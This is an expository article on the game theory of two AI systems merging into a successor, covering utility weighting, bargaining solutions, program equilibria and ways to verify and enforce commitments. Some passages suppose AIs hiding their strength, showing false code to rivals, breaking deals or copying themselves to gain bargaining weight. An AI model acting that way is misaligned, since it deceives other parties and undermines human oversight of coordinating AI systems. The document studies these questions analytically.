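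The coin needn't be fair. With the numbers above, the paperclip AI should accept any coin that gives it more than a 42% chance of winning, since 0.42 × 0.95 is about the 0.40 it expects from a war. The staple AI needs about 43%. Dai had written that each AI would want close to a 50% chance of success, and a reader objected that this should depend on how each AI would fare in a war. If the paperclip AI had a 0.60 chance in a war and the staple AI 0.20, the coin would have to give the paperclip AI between a 63% and a 79% chance of winning.

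A diagram shows why the lottery is needed. Each possible deal is a point, with the paperclip AI's expected utility on one axis and the staple AI's on the other. The Pareto optimal points form the outer edge, or frontier. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler outwards, at an angle set by the weights, until it is about to leave the set of possible deals. Where the frontier curves outwards, as it did for the two factories, the ruler last touches it at one point, so the weights determine one compromise. In Dai's example the frontier is a straight line from (0.95, 0) to (0, 0.94). The ruler last touches it at one end, except at one angle, where it lies along the whole line. The coin toss is in the middle of that line, so no weights select it alone.

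This is consistent with the theorems that favour weighted sums. *A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post about a result proved by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, considers parties that can mix any two policies by lottery. Every Pareto optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum with no negative weights. With weights of 0.94 and 0.95, the coin toss achieves the maximum score of 0.893, but so do both ends of the line. The theorem guarantees weights that make the agreed policy one of the best, but a successor maximising that sum could still choose a different policy.

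Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggested altering the parties' utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves. This can work for a stock of metal that both AIs value linearly. If each AI's utility is its share minus 1% of the square of its share, a successor that weights both utilities equally splits the metal evenly. But one AI gets everything once its weight is about 2% higher than the other's. Dai's example has no halfway outcome for the altered functions to favour, so the AIs would still need a lottery.

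### The loser of the draw

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, thinks these difficulties reveal something wrong with merging by weighted sum. In his example, Alice and Bob both value cake linearly. A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities would give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, the smallest incentive could move all the cake from one to the other. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose utility function the merged agent adopts, but the loser would have a strong incentive to back out.

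Ngo objects more broadly that nothing protects Alice's and Bob's separate interests after the merger. They might want the merged agent to care about fairness between them, but no weighted average of their utility functions includes that value. He considers this especially risky when the parties can't foresee every situation the merged agent will face, which is almost always the case.

One reader replied that Alice has no reason to object if her utility really is linear. If baking is equally likely to be cheaper for Alice or for Bob, an agent that always bakes for whoever is cheaper gives Alice all the cakes half the time. She then gets slightly more than twice as many as she would have had alone, so she gains on average. Ngo accepted this but said the approach fails once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal.

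cousin it argued from the frontier. Two merging AIs should end up on it, because otherwise some other merger would be better for both. The mergers that reach it are the ones that produce an expected-utility maximiser, after a coin toss if the chosen point lies on a flat stretch. Realistic agents care about more than one cake, so he expects the frontier to curve and the coin to be unnecessary.

Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions, their choices may not fit together, leaving the couple short of the Pareto frontier. They could reach it by making one spouse a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account, but the other would have no reason to trust the dictator to continue doing so. Both therefore keep some power and accept the inefficiency, as countries do when they choose democracy.

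The argument from the frontier and Ngo's argument make different assumptions about what the parties can build. The first allows any successor the parties can describe, while Ngo considers only arrangements that the existing agents can put together without handing one of them control. Tossing the coin only after both AIs have given up their power would keep the loser from reneging, since it would have nothing left to fight with, but this works only if neither side has kept any power back.

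### Fairness and the independence axiom

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, goes further and rejects independence, one of the axioms behind expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the dispute, describes the first three as relatively uncontroversial. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer "C with probability $p$, otherwise A" to "C with probability $p$, otherwise B". C is equally likely in both gambles, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

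In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered a job in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if the offer comes. Since Bob will probably get what he wants, they also agree to move to Atlanta if it doesn't come. This plan violates independence, because the chance of moving to California has reversed their choice between the other two cities.

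Garrabrant's rule ranks such a group's plans by the geometric average of the members' expected utilities. For two equally weighted members, this gives the same ranking as multiplying their expected utilities. He gave no figures for the couple, but the reversal appears if Alice's utilities are 4 for Atlanta, 2 for Boston and 2 for California, and Bob's are 1, 3 and 10.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
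|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 19.7 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

A fixed weighted sum can't reproduce this pattern. Moving from Atlanta to Boston lowers Alice's utility by 2 and raises Bob's by 2, so the sum is higher for Boston whenever Bob has the larger weight, whatever the chance of California.

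In the earlier example, a successor that multiplied utilities chose a lottery that both AIs thought was worse. Garrabrant's rule avoids this by multiplying the parties' expected utilities for the whole plan, calculated before the outcome of any lottery is known. A plan that is better for both parties therefore always has the higher product.

The usual objection is that someone could exploit the couple. After the job falls through, a trickster offers to change their destination from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they accept, they have paid for a plan they could have chosen for free. Garrabrant replied that they would turn the offer down, because Bob accepted Atlanta in return for a good chance of California and keeps to the bargain even though he was unlucky. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned how things turned out.

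Readers proposed several ways to keep the axiom. Bob could pay Alice to accept Boston, which might leave both better off than moving to Atlanta, but Garrabrant had chosen such a large decision so that no payment could easily make up for it. Another reader would count "Atlanta after losing the job" as a different outcome from "Atlanta", so that the couple's preferences no longer conflict. The couple could then have a single utility function, but the relative weight it gives to Alice and Bob would depend on whether the job offer came. A third reader thought that Garrabrant had described a sensible rule for collective decisions but should not call it a preference, since Harsanyi's theorem allows only weighted sums as collective preferences.

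The argument from the frontier applies to the couple too. Going to California if possible and otherwise to Atlanta is a Pareto optimal plan, so some weights select it. With the utilities in the table, Alice's weight must be more than 1 but less than 4.5 times Bob's. But with the same weights, the couple would go to Atlanta if California had never been an option, whereas their rule selects Boston in that case. Dai made the general point in the discussion of *A fungibility theorem* that a procedure that always chooses a Pareto optimal outcome can still need different weights for different sets of options, in which case no single weighted sum can replace it.

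The post's author replied that the parties could assign probabilities to the sets of options they might face and choose weights that take all those sets into account. Dai answered that different probabilities would again lead to different weights. He also questioned the need for weights. If the parties have to use some bargaining procedure to find the agreed outcome and then work backwards to the weights, they could instead build an AI that runs the procedure.

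When the merging parties can list the possible situations in advance and hold the same beliefs about them, the argument from the frontier seems right: a weighted sum plus one lottery can achieve anything a cleverer scheme can. Ngo and Garrabrant have the better case when the parties can't make that list.

### Members that stay separate

Ngo's alternative, coalitional agency, treats an agent as a group of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and each of these may itself be a group. When such agents form a coalition, they agree on a procedure for making decisions and keep their own goals. They can choose the procedure by bargaining, much as they would have bargained over outcomes, but they don't need to foresee every decision they will use it to make.

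Ngo wants the procedure to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. A weighted sum fails this test if agents can learn each other's utility functions only by asking, because an agent dividing a cake gets more by exaggerating how much it wants cake. Ngo's model is the familiar method in which one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece.

Cut-and-choose would also work for the 200 tonnes of wire in the earlier example, from which either AI could make 400 crates of its own product. If the paperclip AI puts half of each kind of wire in each lot, it can make 200 crates whichever lot the staple AI takes. Neither has to reveal its utility function. But a paperclip AI that knew the staple AI's needs could exploit the method by putting all the soft wire and nearly a third of the hard wire in one lot. The staple AI would take the other lot, which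 is enough for just over 200 crates of staples, and leave the paperclip AI enough wire for nearly 333 crates of paperclips.

For larger problems, Ngo suggests a prediction market to combine the members' beliefs, an auction to choose their actions and a vote to settle their values. In the auction, members bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect whatever reward it earns, so a member who bids more than the plan is worth loses money. One reader pointed out that a member might still overbid to mislead the others and profit later. Ngo describes these ideas as half-formed, and he has no theorem showing that such a coalition would do as well as a merged agent.

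### When the members disagree about the facts

The parties have agreed on the probabilities so far, but in Dai's second example they don't. Two AIs find an alien object that looks like a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs \$1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

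On its own, each AI would try its guess, because the expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs, as Dai had earlier suggested, would give each guess a 45% chance. It would expect only 1.35 from trying either guess, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

Critch proved what a Pareto optimal successor has to do in such cases. In his model, two parties build a machine that makes a series of observations and acts after each one. The parties have different utility functions and different beliefs about the world. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change its mind. Let $o$ be everything the machine has observed so far, and let $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the two parties gave in advance to those observations, given the machine's actions. A policy is Pareto optimal only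 if there are starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for which every action $a$ maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o, a] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o, a].$$

Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are expectations under the beliefs of party 1 and party 2, so the machine judges what is good for each party by that party's own beliefs. In the safe example, it would value each AI's guess at 2.7 and try both combinations. The factors $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ also shift weight over time towards whichever party better predicted what the machine would observe. If the parties have the same beliefs, the two factors are always equal and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

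The proof uses an imaginary biased coin, tossed at the outset. With probability $w_1$, the world works as party 1 believes and party 1's utility function is the one that counts. Otherwise, the world works as party 2 believes and party 2's utility function counts. Critch showed that a policy is Pareto optimal for the real parties when it is the best policy for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed. This agent learns about the coin from its observations, so when events turn out as party 1 predicted, it gives more weight to party 1's goals as well as party 1's beliefs.

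*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presented the result as a failure of Harsanyi's theorem for parties with different prior beliefs. A peer-reviewed version, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), extended the theorem to machines that make a series of decisions.

Critch illustrated the theorem with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. For each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green, and Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting the cake equally.

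No fixed weights produce this policy. With fixed weights, the robot does the same thing whatever it sees: it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below a third of the total, shares the cake if her weight is between a third and two-thirds, and gives her the whole cake if it is above two-thirds. Under Critch's rule, weights that start equal become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob when the cake looks red. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, against 20 for sharing, so she gets all of it, as if she had won a bet with Bob about the cake's colour.

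The same calculation works for any prediction. Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI start with equal weights, and something happens to which the first had given a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives

$$0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15,$$

and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. After three such events in a row, the weights are about 0.96 and 0.04. If the first event had not happened, the paperclip AI would have been the worse forecaster, and its weight would have fallen to 0.125.

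Both AIs can find these terms attractive beforehand. The paperclip AI thinks it has a 90% chance of ending up with 0.75 and a 10% chance of 0.125, so it expects about 0.69 on average. The staple AI also expects about 0.69, based on its own beliefs.

### Why a party might refuse such terms

The two expected weights add up to 1.38, but the actual weights must add up to 1, so at least one of the AIs is too optimistic. At least one of Alice and Bob is also too optimistic about the cake. The bet always yields a total utility of 30, whereas sharing yields 40, and they prefer the bet only because each is confident that the other is wrong. A party that took the disagreement as a sign that it might be mistaken would have good reason to share.

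A member should be particularly wary if the other party may have seen something it hasn't. Critch assumes that the parties have already taken each other's views into account, but concedes that this is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has observed things she hasn't. She might then do better to trade for his information, perhaps by accepting a lower starting weight.

The terms also make a member's influence depend on the accuracy of its beliefs, which is unrelated to its goals. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, described the only Pareto optimal agent as one that favours the preferences of whoever had the more accurate beliefs. An AI that values staples still values them just as much if it is wrong about physics, but a run of bad predictions could reduce its weight almost to zero. Dai's first example shows that it may get nothing well before then. Once it gets nothing, it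 has the same incentive to back out as the loser of a coin toss.

Pareto optimality does not protect a member from being ignored. Critch notes that a machine that serves only party 1 and ignores party 2 is still Pareto optimal, and that his theorem doesn't account for what each party could get by walking away. The parties may also have reasons to lie, for instance by overstating their alternatives or by misreporting their beliefs to seem to have more at stake.

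Dai raised another difficulty years before Critch's paper, in the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*. Whether a policy counts as an improvement for everyone depends on what the parties believe. A policy that looks best today may not have looked best yesterday, and it isn't clear whether the parties should use their present beliefs or their earlier ones. Critch's theorem uses the beliefs the parties hold when they make the deal, but an updateless agent might use the beliefs it had before it learned anything.

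Whether the agents use their present or original beliefs can change the result. Suppose two updateless AIs began with identical beliefs and came to disagree only because they saw different evidence. If they use their present beliefs, they should bet against each other, and the weights on their utility functions should shift as the bets are settled. If they use their original beliefs, they have nothing to bet on, and Harsanyi's fixed weights are enough. It is therefore doubtful that Critch's shifting weights would apply to such agents.

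## Can AI systems verify and enforce a merger?

Both AIs in the wire example knew how a war would go, could rely on each other to keep a deal, and could tell what the successor would make. Without that knowledge and trust, they may refuse a merger that would leave both better off.

### Hidden strength

Suppose the staple AI doesn't know how strong the paperclip AI is. In an example made up for this reference, the paperclip AI has either an 80% or a 40% chance of winning a war for all the metal, and the staple AI thinks the two are equally likely. War would harm each side as much as losing 5% of the metal, whoever wins. The staple AI makes one offer, a merger in which the successor will use a fixed share of the metal for paperclips. A strong paperclip AI will accept a share of 75% or more, and a weak one will accept 35% or more.

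If the staple AI offers the paperclip AI 75%, it guarantees peace and keeps 25% for staples. If it offers 35%, it keeps 65% when the paperclip AI is weak, but when the paperclip AI is strong the offer leads to a war worth 15% to the staple AI. At even odds the low offer averages 40%, so the staple AI makes it, and half the time the two fight a war that both know is wasteful. The low offer has the higher average unless the staple AI is at least 80% sure that its rival is strong.

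The paperclip AI can't solve this by claiming to be strong, because a weak AI would say the same to get the better offer. It would have to prove its strength, but revealing its weapons might show the staple AI how to defeat them. In the discussion of *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, one reader suggested that AIs might be better than humans at establishing who would win a war. Another replied that as intelligence increases, the ability to detect deception may not grow faster than the ability to deceive.

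The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even superintelligent agents could fail to reach a deal. Two AIs that start from different assumptions may disagree about whether a threat is a bluff, and in machine learning those assumptions may depend on accidents such as a network's random starting values. An AI may also have committed to rejecting unfair offers so that others can't exploit it, while its rival has a different idea of fairness. They could negotiate over whose assumptions or standards to use, but every choice favours one of them, so they would face the same problem again.

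### A promise to accept the result

A deal can also fail when nothing is hidden, if one side would break it. An example from the discussion of Dai's post involves two countries. Both know that A would conquer B with a probability of 0.9, and that the war would cost each of them \$1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the ten faces. But if nothing holds A to the result, it will attack after losing the roll. B's chance of defeat is then

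$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99.$$

To put figures on B's choice, suppose that control of B is worth \$30 trillion to either country.

| Arrangement | A expects (\$ trillion) | B expects (\$ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| War | 26 | 2 |
| Die roll, both accept the result | 27 | 3 |
| Die roll, A attacks if it loses | 29.6 | 0.2 |

Both countries prefer an enforced roll to a war, but B prefers a war to an unenforced roll. An unenforced roll gives B a 90% chance of surrendering and a 10% chance of fighting anyway, so B should agree to it only if it would rather surrender than fight.

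Compensation has the same weakness. B could let A take over in return for a payment that makes up for B's lost 10% chance, but A could seize the payment once it was in control.

A merger avoids this problem once the successor holds all the metal and weapons, so the danger is during the handover. A sceptic in another online discussion argued that a superintelligence able to prove it would cooperate could also fake the proof. The reply was that the AIs don't need such a proof if they build the successor together, using a process in which any deviation by one side helps the other. That would be hard to arrange if one side could win a war at any point during the transfer.

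### Programs that read each other

Unlike a country, an AI may be able to show its rival the exact rule that will decide its behaviour. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models this as a game in which each player submits a computer program to act for it. The programs can read one another's code before they choose an action. They form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

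His first theorem concerns the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier fastener example, each AI gets 0.8 if both make the joint product and 0.5 if neither does, while an AI that defects alone gets 0.9. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If both AIs submit this program, each gets 0.8. If one AI submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the first AI gets at most 0.5.

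The second theorem covers any finite game with any number of players. Each player has a threat point, the lowest expected payoff the others can force on it. Tennenholtz proved that players can reach any feasible combination of payoffs in a program equilibrium, as long as each gets at least its threat point. They all submit the same program, which lists everyone's part in the deal and a punishment for each player. If one player submits something else, the other programs carry out its punishment.

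This would make the die roll enforceable. A and B could each submit a program that accepts the result if the two programs are the same and otherwise goes to war immediately. If A submitted a program that attacked after losing, B's program would detect this before the roll and go to war. A would then expect \$26 trillion from the war instead of \$27 trillion from the roll.

The theorem doesn't say which equilibrium the players will reach. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that cooperation by exact comparison is also fragile. If someone writes a slightly different version of Tennenholtz's program, the two versions will defect against each other. AIs from different developers would first have to agree on the text, which would require further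 bargaining.

### Proofs and simulations

A program can be less strict if it looks for a proof of what its opponent will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this idea for programs with unlimited computing power. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studied a more realistic program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches proofs up to a set length and cooperates only if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate.

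DUPOC cooperates with a copy of itself if the length limit is high enough, even though each program seems to be waiting for the other. When Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the programs would defect.

The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about statements that refer to their own provability. Consider the sentence "If the programs can verify this sentence, they will cooperate." If the programs verify it, they can also prove that they have done so, and therefore that they will cooperate. Finding that proof makes them cooperate. This reasoning proves the sentence, and it is short enough for the programs to find.

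The same logic can produce defection. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect end up defecting against each other, even though the program sounds more generous than DUPOC. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DUPOC plays this program, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. They checked their results with Lean, a computer system for verifying mathematical proofs.

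DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that different proof-based programs also cooperate with each other. However, DUPOC defects against code it can't analyse, even if that code would cooperate. This is a serious limitation for AIs built from large neural networks. Cooper and colleagues say it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about such systems.

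An AI can also run its opponent's program to see what it does. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that has a small probability, say 5%, of cooperating without checking. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If the opponent works the same way, it may start another simulation, but the chain ends when one of the programs cooperates without checking, after 19 simulations on average. An AI that always defected against this program in the fastener game would get 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.52, less than the 0.8 from cooperating.

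With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, so the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go. They proved that this allows any feasible outcome that gives every player more than its threat point. Without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

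### Is the disclosed code the real code?

All these results assume that each AI will run the program it shows. A reader of Dai's post objected that an AI might choose which code to show to get the response it wants from its rival. An AI that trusted such a disclosure would be easy to exploit. More generally, Dai expected superintelligent AIs to be very good at cheating humans, but not necessarily at cheating each other, because their ability to detect cheating would improve too. Neither he nor his critics had evidence about which ability would improve faster.

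Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive a set of probabilities for what their opponent's program might be, instead of its code. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in an evolutionary model where successful programs spread. An imperfect inspection could therefore still help two AIs reach a deal. But in their model, an outside designer decides what each program learns, so the results don't cover an AI that stages its own disclosure.

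Some recent tools check part of what an AI discloses. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) describes a way to confirm that an agent is running the declared language model with the declared prompt and settings. That would expose a substituted model, but it doesn't reveal the declared model's goals. *PCM* (2026) proposes a protocol in which agents' messages carry checkable evidence for their claims, for example that a software test passed or that a customer approved a refund. The messages need this evidence as well as a digital signature, because an agent can sign a false claim. The protocol suits claims about events that leave a record, but there may be no such record of an AI's goals.

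Language models can already predict the behaviour of short programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time with comments and descriptive class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. The models were less accurate on strategies that involve chance.

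In a second experiment, language-model agents wrote programs to play against each other. Code designed mainly to mislead the opponent was common only among agents that the researchers had told to deceive, and these agents didn't score much better than their opponents. The programs were short Python scripts, and both sides saw the real code. A 12% error rate is also more serious in a merger than in a repeated game, because an AI that has handed over its resources can't correct a mistake in the next round.

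Current agents can also fail to keep promises for simpler reasons. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines language-model agents that promise actions they have no means to carry out. Another system could read such an agent's intentions correctly and still be unable to rely on its promise.

### Enforcement without inspection

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to restrict an agent's actions without examining its goals. The agent runs inside a sealed system called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock blocks any action whose proof fails. Both parties can check the Airlock's software before they sign the contract.

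In their example, a travel agency's AI arranges a trip for a family. The AI may spend up to €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When it tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock blocks the booking because the AI can't prove that the hotel qualifies, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest.

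The researchers proved that the agreed limits hold whatever the agent wants. The proof assumes that the agent can't get around the Airlock, and real-world protection also requires accurate models of what the agent's tools do. So far, the construction covers one agent under one contract. Two AIs that already control mines and weapons would first have to put those assets under the Airlock's control, which raises the same question of who disarms first.

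This kind of enforcement suits a treaty better than a merger, because it checks whether actions stay within agreed limits, not what a system is trying to maximise. If it came to need few resources, it would weaken the case for pooling, because trade would use up less of what each side produces.

### What will the successor maximise?

Dai's case for merging relied on the claim that two AIs can check a new system more easily than an existing one. But if the new system is a neural network, they may be unable to predict what it will maximise in unfamiliar situations, even if they watch its training.

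Even a small doubt about the successor can be enough reason for an AI to refuse a merger. In the wire example, when trade lost a tenth of output, the paperclip AI gained only 12 of its 300 crates by merging, so it should refuse if it thinks there is more than a 4% chance that the successor will make nothing it wants. The staple AI gained 84 crates, so it could accept a risk of up to 28%.

A reader of Dai's post questioned whether the AIs would have utility functions that they could combine. An advanced AI might act as if it maximised one, but the function could be inside a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that the AIs might only have to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals. They could then optimise for a weighted average of those parts' outputs, though they would probably have to look inside the networks to agree on the weights. He expected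 that AIs with separable goals could be nearly as intelligent as AIs whose goals were too entangled to isolate, and would outcompete them.

Dai later replied more generally that AIs without explicit utility functions could still negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise between their own. The closest human equivalent might be two people raising a child, but he expected AIs to do it more efficiently and effectively. He also thought that self-improving AIs would probably end up with explicit values, which would protect them from manipulation and from gradual changes in their goals. His reply makes it plausible that AIs could build such a successor without writing down a formula, but they would still need a way to check that it had the values they agreed on.

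### Would better coordinators win?

Dai's post was partly a response to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots respected property law. Hanson found it implausible that AIs would be vastly better at coordination, and said that even agents with identical values could coordinate poorly. Two AIs that both want only paperclips might each build a smelter when one would do, because neither knows the other's plans. Dai answered that most real-world coordination costs seem to come from differences in values.

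Hanson's point could also apply after a merger. In Dai's argument, merging removes the losses from conflicting aims by giving the successor one objective. But if the successor were spread across many mines and computers, its parts would still have to share information and divide up the work.

Dai also argued that competition would favour AIs that coordinate well. He expected designers or evolution to eventually explore a much wider range of minds than biology has produced, including some that should be much better at coordination than humans. Those designs would win, he thought, unless they had to give up too much of something else. A critic replied that selection can also favour agents that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai said he meant cooperation with a mechanism that makes it reciprocal. But it is disputed whether AIs can build such a mechanism, and competition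 can't select for merging if no available design can merge safely.

Other readers expected less dramatic change. One noted that software able to copy itself anywhere might be harder to punish than a person with a body, which would make agreements easier to break. Another expected the ability to coordinate to improve gradually and pointed out that current AIs can't merge.

Human developers face a similar choice between building one AI together and building separate AIs that can bargain safely. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay tends to favour a joint system, because it leaves no separate AIs to bargain with each other and the agreement would be harder to abandon. But its author suspected that the cost of combining and governing two teams would lead many developers to choose compatible systems, and knew of no real case in which parties had merged to solve a coordination problem. International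 projects such as CERN and the International Space Station pooled resources mainly to share costs and expertise. This is only weak evidence about AIs, which might be able to inspect each other and hand over resources in ways that companies and governments can't.

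## How are the weights set, and when does a party walk away?

Two AIs that could verify and enforce a merger would still have to agree on the weights. Even equal weights mean nothing until the parties have a rule for rescaling their utility functions to a common scale before adding them, a step called normalisation.

The simplest rule scales each party's utility so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. Oesterheld pointed out that a millionaire who compromised with a beggar under this rule would devote half of their fortune to the beggar's wishes and get little in return. The rule also favours parties that are easy to please. If one agent cares mainly about a result that is almost never attainable, most decisions barely change its utility. An agent that only sorts outcomes into good and bad can go from 0 to 1 in an ordinary decision, so maximising the sum of utilities nearly always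 favours it.

Oesterheld thought it more promising to rescale the utility functions to have the same variance, a measure of how widely a function's values spread around their average. Treutlein cites a proof by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord that, under strong assumptions about ignorance, this gives all parties equal voting power, meaning that each is equally likely to change which option wins.

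Treutlein objects that equal voting power can still leave a party worse off than with no deal. In his example, two players each get 0 by default. Player 1 can raise player 2's utility by 3 by lowering its own by 1. Player 2's only alternative to its default action would lower player 1's utility by 3 and its own by 1. If the four combinations of actions count equally, the two players' utility functions have the same variance and so get equal weights. The sum is highest when player 1 helps and player 2 takes its default action, which leaves player 1 with −1.

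No deal could have benefited both players in that example, which they could have checked first. But equal weights can also prevent a deal that would benefit both. In the wire example, soft wire suits paperclips exactly as well as hard wire suits staples, so any even-handed normalisation gives the two AIs equal weights. The successor then makes 300 crates of each product. If the AIs could instead divide the wire and trade, losing only 5% of their output, they would have 304 crates of paperclips and 228 of staples, so the paperclip AI would refuse to merge. Yet a successor that made 314 crates of paperclips and 258 of staples would be better for both than trading.

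### Choosing the outcome first

Treutlein therefore recommends choosing the outcome directly and working out the weights afterwards. Economists have proposed several rules for doing so, and the two best known have four requirements in common:

- No party does worse than its disagreement point.
- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- Changing the zero point or scale of a utility function doesn't change the outcome.
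- Swapping the parties' names only swaps their payoffs.

If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the parties' utilities under the deal and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their utilities without one, the Nash bargaining solution, used earlier for Alice and Bob, maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2).$$

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the highest utilities each could get without pushing the other below its disagreement point, the solution is the Pareto optimal outcome for which

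$$\frac{u_1 - d_1}{m_1 - d_1} = \frac{u_2 - d_2}{m_2 - d_2}.$$

Suppose the alternative to a merger is the war from the wire example, which gives the paperclip AI an expected 180 crates and the staple AI 120. If the merger makes 300 crates each of paperclips and staples, the gains are 120 and 180, and their product is 21,600. Switching a tonne of hard wire to paperclips would change the gains to 121 and 177, with a product of 21,417. Switching a tonne of soft wire to staples would change them to 117 and 181, with a product of 21,177. Both are lower than 21,600, so the Nash solution is 300 crates each.

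The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. The paperclip AI could get at most 360 crates while leaving its rival 120, a gain of 180. The staple AI could get at most 340, a gain of 220. The successor can give both AIs about 71% of these gains, which comes to 308 crates of paperclips and 276 of staples.

The rules differ because each adds a fifth requirement. Nash's is that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the outcome. Kalai and Smorodinsky's is that a party shouldn't end up with less when new options raise the most it could get and leave the other party's maximum unchanged. Suppose the staple AI has room to store only 300 crates. The Nash solution is still 300 each, since it never involved storing more. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to 315 crates of paperclips and 255 of staples, because the most the staple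 AI could get is now lower.

Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because it also emerges from a model of haggling. In the model, two parties take turns making offers, and each rejection carries a small risk that the talks collapse. As that risk approaches zero, the deal they reach approaches the Nash solution.

He also considers three players, two of whom share the same goal, who have one unit of gain to divide between the two goals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal, which he thinks short-changes the pair. The Nash solution gives their shared goal two-thirds, because their gain enters the product twice. This may be reasonable for people, but it would give an AI a reason to copy itself before the talks. (With three or more parties, the Nash solution can also be unstable, because some of them may do better by leaving.)

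### From the outcome to the weights

Once the parties have chosen a Nash solution, they can read suitable weights from their gains. If the gains are $g_1$ and $g_2$, and a small change to the deal adds $e_1$ to one party's utility and $e_2$ to the other's, the product of the gains rises by about

$$e_1 g_2 + e_2 g_1 = g_1 g_2\left(\frac{e_1}{g_1} + \frac{e_2}{g_2}\right).$$

No feasible change from the Nash solution makes the sum of the parties' percentage changes in gain positive. The solution therefore also maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, in which each party's weight is one divided by its gain at that solution.

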